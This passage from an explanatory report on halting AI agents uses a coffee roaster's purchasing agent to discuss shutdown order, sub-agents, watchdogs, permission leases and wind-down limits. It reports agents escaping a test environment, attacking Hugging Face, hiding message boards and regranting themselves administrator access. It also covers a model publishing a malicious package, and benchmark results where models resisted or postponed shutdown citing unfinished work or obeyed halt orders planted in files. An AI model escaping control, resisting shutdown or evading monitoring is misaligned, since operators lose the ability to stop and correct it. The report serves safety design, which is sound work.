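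Joshi notes on card S1 that an entry handed to the operating system survives if the process is killed. To survive a power loss, the entry must also be forced onto the storage device, which is slower. Joshi's harness only hands entries to the operating system, so the successful tests do not cover a power loss.

For the packaging order, this could lead to the most expensive mistake. The harness logs the intention, sends the order, and loses power before the log entry reaches the disk. When the computer restarts, the log contains nothing about packaging, as if the order had never been sent. A successor who trusts the log will place a new order under a new key, and the supplier will accept both. A missing entry is therefore good evidence that an action wasn't taken only if the harness forces each intention onto the disk, or sends a copy to another machine, before acting. Forcing every write might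 add a few hundredths of a second per call, a small delay when an order is worth $40,000. Operators who may have to cut the power should know which of these methods the harness uses.

### Keeping records and erasing sensitive data

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's work will contain things a company should not keep for long. The roaster's log may include customers' emails, suppliers' confidential prices and passwords that appeared in a tool's output. Someone who has just halted an agent may want to delete its workspace at once to contain a leak. People in the EU can also ask a company to erase their personal data, although the law makes exceptions, such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim.

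The harness can avoid some of this conflict by never logging what a successor will not need. A successor does not need the agent's passwords, only a list of the accounts they opened, so that someone can revoke the passwords. In place of a long attachment, the log can hold a digest, a short code calculated from the file. The roaster can use the digest to check whether a copy matches the original, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. A digest would not be enough for the café's email, because the sales staff need the price, quantity and deadline until Friday.

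Append-only logs make erasure difficult by design. One solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. To erase the data, the company destroys the key. The entry stays in the log, so the sequence of actions is still visible, but the encrypted data can no longer be read. The roaster should not destroy a person's key while their entry is still on the list of unknowns. It should also keep the keys out of the agent's reach, since an agent that could destroy them could destroy the evidence.

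The conflict is most severe when the sensitive data is the reason for the halt. Suppose the agent has copied the roaster's customer list into a folder that outsiders can open. Leaving the folder open prolongs the leak, but deleting it removes the only exact record of whose details were exposed. The roaster should first close public access, then make one encrypted copy that only a named investigator can open, and delete the folder. It should also set a date for deleting the investigator's copy, or it will keep a second copy of the list indefinitely.

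## Delegated, scheduled and dependent processes

A dependent process is any sub-agent, scheduled job, service or person that relies on the agent or whose work the agent started. For example, the head of purchasing can learn from a good log that the agent started a freight negotiation on Tuesday afternoon, but the negotiation continues until someone ends it. The requirements of a halt depend on how each process is connected to the agent.

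| Connection to the agent | Example | What a halt requires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent started it | The freight sub-agent (E) and the nightly job (F) | Someone ends it or knowingly keeps it |
| The agent's silence triggers it | The watchdog (G) | Someone disables the trigger before the agent stops |
| It relies on the agent's work | A café that orders beans by email | A replacement takes over before the agent stops, unless the café can wait |

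A process can belong in two rows. Suppose the agent set up the nightly job and the warehouse now relies on it to keep beans in stock. Switching it off would prevent bad orders tonight but might cause a shortage later in the week.

### Making shutdown reach new agents

Soares and colleagues require that an agent build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. Utility indifference, the correction term described earlier, fails this requirement. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent's corrected score is S + (N − S) = N, where N is the expected score for normal work and S is the expected score for shutting down.

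Suppose the agent can build a freight sub-agent with a stop function, for which N is 9.9 and S is 5, or a slightly cheaper one that nobody can stop, for which N is 10 and S is −1,000. If nobody presses the button, the agent compares 9.9 with 10. If someone does, it compares 5 + (9.9 − 5) with −1,000 + (10 + 1,000), which again comes to 9.9 against 10. The agent therefore builds the unstoppable sub-agent to gain 0.1, and it would do so however low S was.

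Soares and colleagues prove this in general. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site and will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machines stop on command. They note that another version of the technique avoids this failure but leaves the agent acting on false beliefs. Telling the agent to preserve shutdown above all else would not work either, because it might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. They leave open how much it should use for this.

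*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to meet all the conditions, even for agents that create further agents. Its guarantee limits the probability of a violation and holds only if the agent has learned its values accurately and plans nearly optimally.

In today's systems, the harness can take this choice away from the model. If only the harness can start sub-agents, it can give each one a stop function. But an agent that can run commands may be able to launch a program directly, and this protection would not cover that program.

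### Holtman on sub-agents and stopping

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tries to restore the missing incentive in a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns most by building petrol cars until people press a button, after which it should build electric ones. Holtman adds a large penalty for any situation in which the agent could not do at least tolerably well after a press.

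In one simulation, the agent can build a second petrol-car line run by a sub-agent. A stoppable sub-agent costs the same as an unstoppable one, and the agent is indifferent between them unless the penalty is applied. It then builds the stoppable one. The stop signal still takes one time step to reach the second line, which builds ten more petrol cars in the meantime.

The penalty works here because petrol cars count against the agent after a press. Holtman then considers a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines. The score after a press counts finished cars, not engines, so the agent has no reason to make this sub-agent stoppable. The roaster could make the same mistake by telling the agent to stop buying coffee and then checking only for coffee purchases, in which case the freight sub-agent would go on negotiating.

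Holtman discusses several remedies. An agent that is unsure what it will be doing later will probably want sub-agents that it can stop and redirect, and Holtman's proof assumes that this is enough. Society could also make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. However, the first remedy relies on the agent to send the stop signal, which it cannot do after a hard stop, so the harness or a person needs a separate way to reach each sub-agent.

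A penalty for leaving unstoppable sub-agents behind would be more direct, but someone would have to define both "sub-agent" and "stopped" without loopholes. The roaster would struggle to decide whether "sub-agent" includes a program that a colleague launched because the agent asked for it by email, or the carrier's booking software, which may be running only because the freight sub-agent requested a quote. To define "stopped", Holtman suggests measuring motion and energy use in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This suits a factory better than an office, because a freight sub-agent that is waiting for the carrier's reply uses almost no computing power, yet will act as soon as the reply comes.

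Holtman's hardest case is a hobby club that the agent started and pays for, whose members build petrol engines for the agent's cars for fun. Once someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably stop paying. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must prevent the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman proposes property rights as a starting point for drawing the boundary. Under that rule, if the roaster's agent had arranged to share a delivery van with a neighbouring bakery, the roaster could end its own share of the contract but could not cancel the bakery's deliveries. The bakery would still need notice in time to find another partner.

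### Coordinated shutdown as an algorithm

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Qinghua Lu describes a procedure called coordinated shutdown. It begins before any halt order, with a register that lists all the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions this work uses. A program called the shutdown controller uses the register to carry out the shutdown. The agents must not be able to change the register or the controller.

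Lu puts two steps before the agent's stop. The controller must first disable any task that the agent's silence would trigger, and a trusted replacement must first take over any service that has to continue. The rest of the order is open. One sequence that respects both rules is:

1. Block the agent, and everything it has started, from starting anything new.
2. Look up the agent's work in the register, then the work started by that work, and so on until nothing new turns up.
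3. Disable silence triggers, schedules, and any saved instructions or settings that could restart the work.
4. Bring in replacements for services that must continue.
5. Cancel running and pending tasks.
6. End the agent's process.
7. Revoke the permissions that the agent and its dependent processes used.

An independent check then establishes whether anything is still running.

Step 1 is an addition to Lu's description. Without it, the agent might treat a cancelled sub-agent as one that had failed and start another. Step 2 has to repeat because dependent processes can have dependants of their own. If the freight sub-agent has started a program that checks fuel prices every five minutes, a single search under the purchasing agent's name will find the sub-agent but miss the program.

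Revoking permissions last lets the controller use the agent's accounts to cancel tasks. If the agent is doing damage, the roaster should revoke its permissions first and have someone cancel the tasks with a different login. The roaster may also have to skip step 4, since a gap in service can be less serious than a few more minutes of damage.

Lu wrote the procedure for test environments and reports no trial of it. Lu also warns that if the register is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones. Interrupting them usually wastes some computing time in a test environment, but at the roaster it might stop the payroll program.

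### The sub-agent, the nightly job and the watchdog

The order of the steps matters most for the watchdog. In the earlier timeline, an engineer shut down the new copy of the agent before it had sent anything. The table shows what could happen if no engineer intervened, and how a different order avoids it.

| Time since the halt order | Agent ended first | Watchdog disabled first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The controller ends the agent | The controller blocks new processes and stops the watchdog from restarting the agent |
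| 10 seconds | The controller cancels the freight sub-agent | The controller suspends the nightly job |
| 20 seconds | The controller suspends the nightly job | The controller cancels the freight sub-agent |
| 30 seconds | Nothing is running | The controller ends the agent |
| 60 seconds | The watchdog notices the silence and starts a new copy | The watchdog notices the silence and does nothing |
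| 70 seconds | The copy finds that nobody has arranged freight and starts a second sub-agent | Nothing is running |

In the first sequence, the controller ends or suspends every process it intended to, and the halt looks complete for half a minute. After that, the roaster has a new agent with working logins, and a carrier hears from a second negotiator that has no information about the first one's offers.

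Killing the watchdog may not work, because some systems have another program that restarts it. The watchdog may also be guarding other software that the roaster wants to keep running. A better design is a "halted" marker that the watchdog checks before every restart. The controller sets the marker, the agent cannot remove it, and it stays in place when the computer reboots. Some silence triggers are worth keeping, such as a program that phones the head of purchasing when the agent goes quiet, provided that it can't also restart the agent.

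If the freight sub-agent's last message offered $1,800 for a shipment, the carrier can still accept after the sub-agent is shut down, and nobody at the roaster will be reading the reply. The register entry should name the carrier and point to the latest offer, so that a member of staff can withdraw it or continue the negotiation.

The nightly job is easy to suspend, but someone has to work out how long the warehouse can manage without it. Suppose the job runs at 02:00, and the roaster will have 180 kilograms of its house blend left on Tuesday evening. It uses 60 kilograms a day, and deliveries take two days. If the job misses Wednesday's run and places the order on Thursday, the beans arrive early on Saturday, just after the old stock runs out. If it misses Thursday's run too, the roaster has no house blend on Saturday. The job can therefore safely stay suspended for one night. After that,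 a person has to either place the order by hand, or repair the stock records and switch the job back on.

### Permissions that expire

Coordinated shutdown depends on finding every process, but a lease works even if someone misses one. Leases can cover permissions as well as locks. A process may act only while it holds a current permission, which lapses unless someone renews it. The roaster halts the process by no longer renewing its permission.

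Holtman describes a stop button that works this way. A remote operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that allows it to keep pursuing its normal goal. If the messages stop, the agent acts as if the button had been pressed. To disable the button, the agent would have to forge the messages, which would require the centre's secret key.

For the roaster's processes, the service that receives the request should check the lease, because a process that checks its own lease may ignore the result or act on it too late. If the nightly job needed a fresh permission every evening, a halt order at 15:00 would prevent the 02:00 orders even if nobody remembered the job. The watchdog could still start a new copy of the agent, but the copy could not buy anything.

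A longer lease lets an agent keep running through longer failures of the renewal service, but it also lets a process that nobody can reach run for longer. Suppose a permission lasts ten minutes and the harness renews it every two minutes, retrying constantly if a renewal fails. An unreachable process may then continue for up to ten minutes after the last renewal. The agent can survive any failure of the renewal service that lasts less than eight minutes, but a longer failure can stop the agent when nobody wanted it to stop.

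If such failures happen four times a year and each costs the roaster $2,000 in delayed orders, the ten-minute lease costs $8,000 a year. With a one-hour lease, only a failure of 58 minutes or more would stop the agent. If that happens once every two years at the same cost per failure, the average falls to $1,000 a year. But an unreachable sub-agent could then keep negotiating for an hour after the halt order. The roaster could set different lease lengths for different permissions, such as ten minutes for buying coffee and a day for reading stock figures.

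Delays can also add up. Suppose the harness renews the agent's permission for ten minutes at a time, and the agent does the same for a sub-agent. If the agent renews the sub-agent's permission just before its own expires, the sub-agent could keep running for almost 20 minutes after the harness last renewed the agent's. To prevent this, no sub-agent's permission should expire later than that of the agent that started it.

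An accidental lapse can leave a transaction half finished as well as delay work. If the agent's permission lapses after it buys the coffee but before it sells the futures, the roaster has an unprotected purchase, even though nobody ordered a halt. The harness should refuse to start the purchase unless enough time remains on the lease to complete the sale too. It should also tell a person when a lease lapses unexpectedly. One broken renewal service would stop all the company's agents at about the same time, so the roaster needs enough staff, or enough spare capacity in the service, to cope with that.

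### OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The aftermath shows that clean-up can continue long after visible activity stops.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
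| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
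| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version from the same family |

The reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's staff and software detected and stopped the activity on their own systems. But they had no way to stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks from 13 to 19 July. A week passed between the last recorded action at Hugging Face and the discovery of who was running the agents.

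Both companies had a lot to clean up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected machines, replacing stolen credentials and, as a precaution, starting a wider replacement of secrets. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens. When it published the disclosure, it was still working out whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data.

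On its own side, OpenAI lists six groups of running programs that its staff ended in the first hours of 20 July, 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages, and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines. Some material was in an account on a third company's storage service, and OpenAI had to preserve it as evidence before removing it. On 28 July OpenAI was still notifying the owners of services on which agents had used other people's accounts.

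An earlier clean-up had worked only briefly. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board the agents had made there. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages for each other. OpenAI notes that these agents had been trained while the first board was in use. Some of what survived the clean-up may therefore have been learned behaviour, which a register of processes would not list.

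On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Agents with a stolen signing key can issue themselves new permissions, so a lease offers no protection unless the key is out of their reach. OpenAI's chronology also lists access tokens issued on 9 July that were valid for a year.

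The register in Lu's procedure would have helped with only part of this. Most of the agents had not started one another but were working on separate tests and found each other's messages, so searching for one agent's dependants would have missed the others. Lu adds that the controller may also have to stop work that others began after using an agent's saved information, but someone would have to read the messages to find out who had acted on them. The version that OpenAI found on 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, suggests that even a company's list of its own running models can be incomplete.

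### A package on other people's computers

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package during a misconfigured security test, and that the package ran on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, a public collection of software for the Python programming language. Anyone can download a package from PyPI and run it without further contact with its publisher.

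A published package is one of the most awkward dependent processes because ending the test does not affect it. Removing it from the collection prevents new downloads but leaves existing copies in place. Those copies are on computers whose owners did not ask for the test and may not know of it, so the publisher can only warn them and tell them what to remove. A register entry would at least record the package's name, version and time of publication, which owners would need to search for it. If the roaster's agent had published a faulty price list that cafés' ordering systems download every morning, the roaster would have a similar but easier task.

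### Replacements and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

People who rely on an agent may first learn of any trouble when it halts. If cafés email their orders to the roaster's agent, a replacement has to read those emails when the agent stops. The replacement can be a person, a simpler program or another agent, but it should not be a copy that reads the same saved instructions if those instructions were the reason for the halt.

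If the replacement takes over before the agent stops, the two overlap briefly and might both accept the same order from a café and book two deliveries. The roaster can avoid this by at first letting the replacement read everything but send nothing. The controller then moves the permission to send from the agent to the replacement in one step, and shuts down the agent only after the replacement has answered a test message.

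Sometimes users get no such handover. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, as *The Law of Stop* recounts, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to a headline Perez cites from the news site Axios, the notice was 90 minutes. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after 19 days.

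The directive did not cover American users, but they also lost access because the company could not separate them from other users. Lu expects incomplete records to cause the same problem on a much smaller scale. Mythos 5 had gone to a small group that included cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, who may have been more vulnerable than most to a sudden loss of access. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, which probably limited the harm, since few companies rebuild their work around a model that quickly. The same order a year later could have interrupted many more agents partway through their tasks.

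A provider in this position does not know what each user has under way, so users have to arrange replacements for their agents' work themselves. If the roaster's agent ran on a model that was about to become unavailable in 90 minutes, the head of purchasing could use the time to sell the futures, suspend the nightly job and put a colleague in charge of the cafés' emails. If the warning reached only the provider, the roaster would first notice a problem when the agent stopped answering.

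## How much an agent may still do after a halt order

After the halt order, someone still has to sell the futures, withdraw the freight offer and answer the cafés' emails. The purchasing agent could do most of this within seconds, but the head of purchasing has just told it to stop, perhaps because it made a mistake. How much the agent may still do depends on the reason for the order, the damage the agent could cause and who else could do the work.

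### The argument for a wind-down by the agent

The case for letting the agent carry out its own wind-down rests on three premises:

1. Some stops leave a harm, or a risk of harm, that only further action can remove.
2. The agent often knows best what is still open, and can act soonest.
3. Whoever knows best and can act soonest should take the necessary steps.

If all three are true, the agent should have authority for some further action after a halt order.

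The coffee purchase supports the first premise, because the roaster stays exposed to price changes until someone sells the futures. Most of the other open items can wait for a person or are the shutdown controller's job, so the premise justifies a few urgent steps but not a general clean-up.

The second premise is partly true. The agent's conversation may show why it bought the coffee and which futures it meant to sell, but anyone who can read a good log can get the same information from it. The agent's speed is harder to replace. In the earlier timeline, the head of purchasing took 30 minutes to sell the futures, and the coffee lost $4,000 in value in the meantime. The price could equally have risen, so a faster sale reduces risk but doesn't always save money.

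The third premise is the weakest because it leaves out whether the agent's judgement is sound. A company would not ask an accountant suspected of fraud to close the books, even if that accountant knew them best. And even when the agent's judgement is sound, a separate program with access to the log might sell the futures just as quickly. The argument shows only that someone or something must act soon, not that the agent must.

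### What a halt order implies about the agent

People often order a halt because they have stopped trusting the agent. Suppose the roaster's agent malfunctions on 1% of days. The head of purchasing halts it on all of those days and on 2% of the other days, for example because plans have changed. Over 10,000 days, there would be 100 halts with a malfunction and 198 without. The agent malfunctions on only 1% of all days, but on about a third of the days when it is halted.

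Whether this risk is acceptable depends on what the agent is still able to do. Let q be the probability that the agent is malfunctioning, B the benefit of a wind-down by a sound agent, and L the loss if a malfunctioning agent has the same authority. On average, the wind-down is worth allowing if:

> (1 − q) · B > q · L, or equivalently q < B / (B + L)

Suppose protecting the coffee half an hour sooner is worth $1,000 to the roaster. If the agent keeps all its logins and could do $100,000 of damage, q has to be below about 1%. If the harness only lets it sell futures for coffee it has already bought, the worst loss might be $4,000, and q can be as high as 20%.

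Even this narrow permission is too broad when a third of halted agents are malfunctioning. It would be acceptable if the head of purchasing had said the halt was due to a change of plan, because the order would then not be evidence of a fault.

### Unfinished work as a reason to continue

Permission to tidy up is also hard to limit, because an agent can describe almost any remaining step as tidying. The roaster's agent could treat correcting the 600 outdated stock records as tidying, and so complete the task it was told to abandon.

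*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* proposes a standard for halt messages that requires an agent to issue no further commands and not to treat an unfinished task as a reason to continue. The agent should complete only the smallest step needed to leave the system in a safe state, then report what it did.

In the study's server health check, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. After the halt order, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. They mentioned the order in all 20 trials where it came as a message in the conversation, but still finished the task. They never mentioned it when it came in a command's output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same set-up.

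Agents may be more likely to decline a task at the start than to abandon one already under way. In a related test, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials when a server displayed a notice barring automated access before the agent had run any commands. The notice and the task were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, and these are also older models.

*ShutdownMod* tested seven newer models by giving each one six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks and sessions, 63,000 tests in all. The table shows how often the models failed to comply.

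| Source of the recordings | All seven models | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks at a command line) | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
| SWE-chat (developers' sessions with an agent) | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

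Agents that did not comply often cited unfinished work. In the developer sessions, 25.8% of noncompliant responses put the task first and another 8.0% described the work as nearly finished. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then tried to postpone the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. In another test, it responded to a budget warning by hurrying to apply a fix. An agent that learns it has a 60-second grace period might also rush to finish its work.

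The timing of the request had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, but on Terminal-Bench it peaked around the middle. Non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when the agent was told that its task had been cancelled and its changes would not be used, perhaps because it then had no reason to finish.

Other experiments have found that some models resist shutdown, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites evidence that clearer instructions can prevent this.

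### Would the scoring penalise a wind-down?

In *ShutdownMod*, an agent can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for confirmation that the request is genuine. Postponing, refusing and proposing almost any task command all count as non-compliance. An agent would therefore score as non-compliant if it sold the roaster's futures before stopping, but as compliant if it stopped immediately and left the coffee unprotected.

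Some of the responses counted as non-compliant were arguably obedient. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses whose reasons the researchers classified accepted the order and asked for no extra time, but used the "postpone" command. Leaving these out would lower the non-compliance rate only from 1.4% to about 1.2%. The researchers had no category for agents that wanted to prevent harm, so the results do not show how many were attempting a legitimate closing step. Probably few were, since stopping a software task midway usually leaves little worse than half-edited code.

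*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* measures stopping more strictly than its own standard requires, because it counts even a minimal step towards a safe state as a failure to stop. As the paper acknowledges, this measure cannot distinguish an agent that is wrapping up from one that is ignoring the halt. A fairer test for the roaster's agent would count as failures only commands outside an agreed list of closing steps, and would also check the state the agent leaves behind.

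The same paper also describes an interceptor in the harness that scans every tool result and ends the loop as soon as it finds a halt message, without relying on the model. In a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs, as its design guarantees. Without it, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total. But the interceptor is a hard stop, so it would also block a protective sale of futures.

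### Halt orders from strangers

Agents that readily obey halt orders may also obey false ones. *ShutdownMod* hid a shutdown request, as an outsider might, in files and database results that the agents read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12. Qwen never stopped, but it also failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine requests on the same benchmark when it had no means of checking them.

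If the roaster's agent behaved like Gemini, a competitor might be able to stop it with one sentence in an invoice. Letting the agent wind down its business after a halt order makes a forged halt order more dangerous, because the competitor could also trigger a sale of futures or many cancellations at a time it chose.

A digital signature can show who sent an order. In *ShutdownMod*'s main tests, a control program signed each request with the operator's private key. The agent had a code identifying that key and could ask the program to check the signature. Each signature covered the task's identifier, so that nobody could reuse an order from one task in another.

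Compliance was usually better with this system. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance fell from 23.0% without it to zero with it. Qwen's fell from 47.5% to 11.7%, while DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 6.7% to 8.5%. But a signature does not guarantee that an agent will obey. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the program had confirmed that the request was genuine.

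It would be safer for the harness to check the signature and act on it without asking the model, so that the model's doubts cannot delay the halt. In 38.6% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious, but few of those agents checked the signature.

Some stops should need little or no authentication. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of an escalator, which anyone may stop because the danger is obvious and stopping is usually safe, although an unnecessary stop can injure riders. The roaster could let any employee block new purchases for ten minutes but require a signed order from the head of purchasing to start a wind-down.

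### The incentive problem

Rewarding an agent for a clean wind-down gives it preferences about the world after its halt, which can change how it behaves before the order. In the simplest model of Soares and colleagues, the shutdown score does not depend on what the agent leaves behind.

Suppose the roaster changes this score to discourage untidy shutdowns. Normal work and a tidy shutdown are each worth 10, but a shutdown that leaves the coffee unprotected is worth 6. The agent has just bought the coffee, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button before it can sell the futures. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If it gives up one point of normal work to reduce the chance of a press to one in ten, its expected score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7. The penalty for an untidy shutdown therefore gives the agent a reason to delay its own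 halt.

A bonus has the opposite effect, giving the agent a reason to provoke a halt order. If a tidy shutdown is worth 12 and the agent can always achieve one, it expects 11 when it leaves the button alone. If it gives up a point to raise the chance of a press to 90%, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.7.

Utility indifference, the correction described earlier, removes both incentives by compensating the agent for the difference. After a press, the agent still scores more for a tidy ending, so it would sell the futures if it had permission. But before a press, it would give no weight to how untidy a halt might be. It would buy all 100 tonnes at once rather than in four protected lots if that saved one dollar. The roaster can therefore reward good conduct during a wind-down, but it needs a separate rule, such as a purchase limit in the harness, to keep a safe wind-down possible.

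Soares and colleagues also distrust penalties in general, because they encourage an agent to look for loopholes in the definition of what is penalised. An agent penalised for each open item could leave items off its list, so the score should come from the harness's log, not the agent's own report.

One way to avoid the problem is to define shutdown without reference to the outside world. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, describes an AI that suspends itself "safely to disk" when someone presses a button. Such an agent needs no preferences about coffee prices after it halts, but someone else has to sell the futures.

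### An agent whose goal is to shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would get useful work from such a system by blocking its shutdown until it had completed its tasks. If it escaped their control, it would shut itself down.

If a halt order gave this kind of agent access to its off switch, it would stop at once and leave the coffee unprotected. The roaster could instead withhold the switch until the agent has finished the wind-down and the harness confirms that the coffee is safe. The agent would then want to finish quickly, but it would take the fastest acceptable route, even if that meant selling the coffee to a dealer at a $6,000 loss instead of hedging for $500.

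The agent might also misbehave so that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can learn from such failures and change the agent's environment. They suggest, among other things, a "slow shutdown", which leaves the agent with slightly too little computing power to cause trouble or speed up its own shutdown. This might discourage misbehaviour, but it could also leave the agent unable to sell the futures.

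According to their paper, an agent that seeks only a temporary shutdown might first protect itself against a permanent one, for example by setting up digital defences. If the roaster's agent expected to resume on Monday, it might save copies of its logins and describe this as preparation for an orderly restart.

An agent can also have a reason to keep working after it has reached a goal, because it can never be completely certain of success. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down largely avoids this problem, since an agent that has shut down cannot keep checking. But an agent whose goal is to leave everything in order could, without a deadline, keep asking the supplier to confirm the same cancellation.

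### POST-agency and a fixed closing period

Another proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent has "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. A POST-agent may prefer a good five-minute run to a bad five-minute run, but it has no preference between a five-minute run and a six-minute one. It therefore has no reason to resist shutdown in order to run for longer.

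Thorstad objects that extra time is sometimes valuable. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because it can then collect more coins. A POST-agent chooses at random between the short and the long game, no matter how many coins the long game offers.

The same weakness appears in the example of the roaster's coffee. If stopping at once and selling the futures first lead to runs of different lengths, a POST-agent has no preference between them, and whether it protects the coffee is a matter of chance. A fixed closing period could solve this. Suppose the harness ends the agent exactly 60 seconds after the order, whatever the agent does. Selling the futures and doing nothing then give runs of the same length, so the agent can prefer to sell without also wanting more time. Its preferences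 would have to depend on the state it leaves behind, and combining such preferences with a fixed closing period would need testing.

### When the right response depends on the circumstances

In Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem, the goal is to create an agent that shuts down on request "in circumstances C", does not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The qualifier allows for the possibility that different situations call for different behaviour. The paper concentrates on situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, but winding down an ordinary task such as a coffee purchase needs the same flexibility.

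Thorstad also argues that an agent should treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would do more harm than it had estimated, especially if people express strong concern. On this view, the agent may do much less after being told "halt, someone may have stolen your logins" than after "halt, we have changed suppliers".

An agent that decides for itself which circumstances apply may conclude that they call for one more step. The person who gives the halt order should therefore state the reason for it, and the harness should translate that reason into limits that the model cannot change.

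### Four ways to limit a wind-down

A time limit is the simplest bound, and many computer systems already use one. On Linux and similar systems, the SIGTERM signal is a request for a program to end. The program can save its work and close its connections first, or it can ignore the signal. SIGKILL ends the program immediately, and the program cannot intercept it. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, normally sends SIGTERM, waits 30 seconds by default, and then sends SIGKILL to anything still running.

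A time limit does not limit how much an agent can do in that time. An agent trading at the average rate of Knight Capital's faulty router could make about 44,000 trades in a 30-second grace period. The deadline can also create an in-doubt action if the agent sends an order in the last second and the harness kills the agent before the reply arrives. The harness could reduce this risk by refusing new actions in the final ten seconds.

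A fixed list limits which actions an agent can take. The roaster's list might allow the agent to sell futures for up to 100 tonnes, send the freight carrier a standard message and write a handover note, once each, and the harness would reject everything else. Such a list is easy to enforce and audit, but it cannot cover a commitment that nobody anticipated, and a permitted step may be wrong in the situation.

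A third option is to allow only actions that reduce exposure. Let e be the unprotected amount of coffee in tonnes, and let d be the change that a trade would make to it. The harness allows the trade only if:

> |e + d| < |e|

If the roaster has 100 unprotected tonnes, selling futures for 75 tonnes leaves 25 unprotected, so the harness allows it. Selling futures for 250 tonnes would leave the roaster exposed to a price rise on 150 tonnes, so the harness blocks it. This rule works for amounts that nobody listed in advance. It still needs a price limit, because the agent could reduce exposure by selling at a very low price.

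The calculation must include both the coffee and the futures. Some exchanges offer "reduce-only" orders, which go through only if they shrink an existing position on that exchange. The roaster has not sold any futures yet, so if the protective sale were placed as a reduce-only order, the exchange would treat it as a new position and reject it. A reduce-only rule is also little help with promises to cafés or half-updated records, which have no single number to reduce.

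The fourth option is to give the agent no further authority and have a separate program or a person carry out the wind-down. A program can read the harness's log and sell the futures with its own login, almost as fast as the agent could. But someone has to build and maintain it, and it can handle only the cases its developers foresaw. A person can deal with unexpected cases but may be slow or unavailable.

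### Matching the limits to the reason for the halt

The standard in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* lets a halt message state a reason, such as an operator's request, a change freeze, an exceeded budget, an anomaly or a suspected compromise. The table lists how the roaster could respond to each.

| Reason for the halt | Who carries out the wind-down | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The company has changed its plans | The agent | A fixed list and a time limit |
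| The company has frozen changes to some of its systems | The agent | The same list, without any step that would alter those systems |
| The agent has exceeded its budget | The agent or a separate program | Only steps that reduce exposure, within a small allowance for fees |
| The agent is behaving in unexplained ways | A separate program | A hard stop for the agent, then only steps that reduce exposure |
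| Someone may have taken control of the agent | A person with a separate login | A hard stop and immediate revocation of the agent's credentials |

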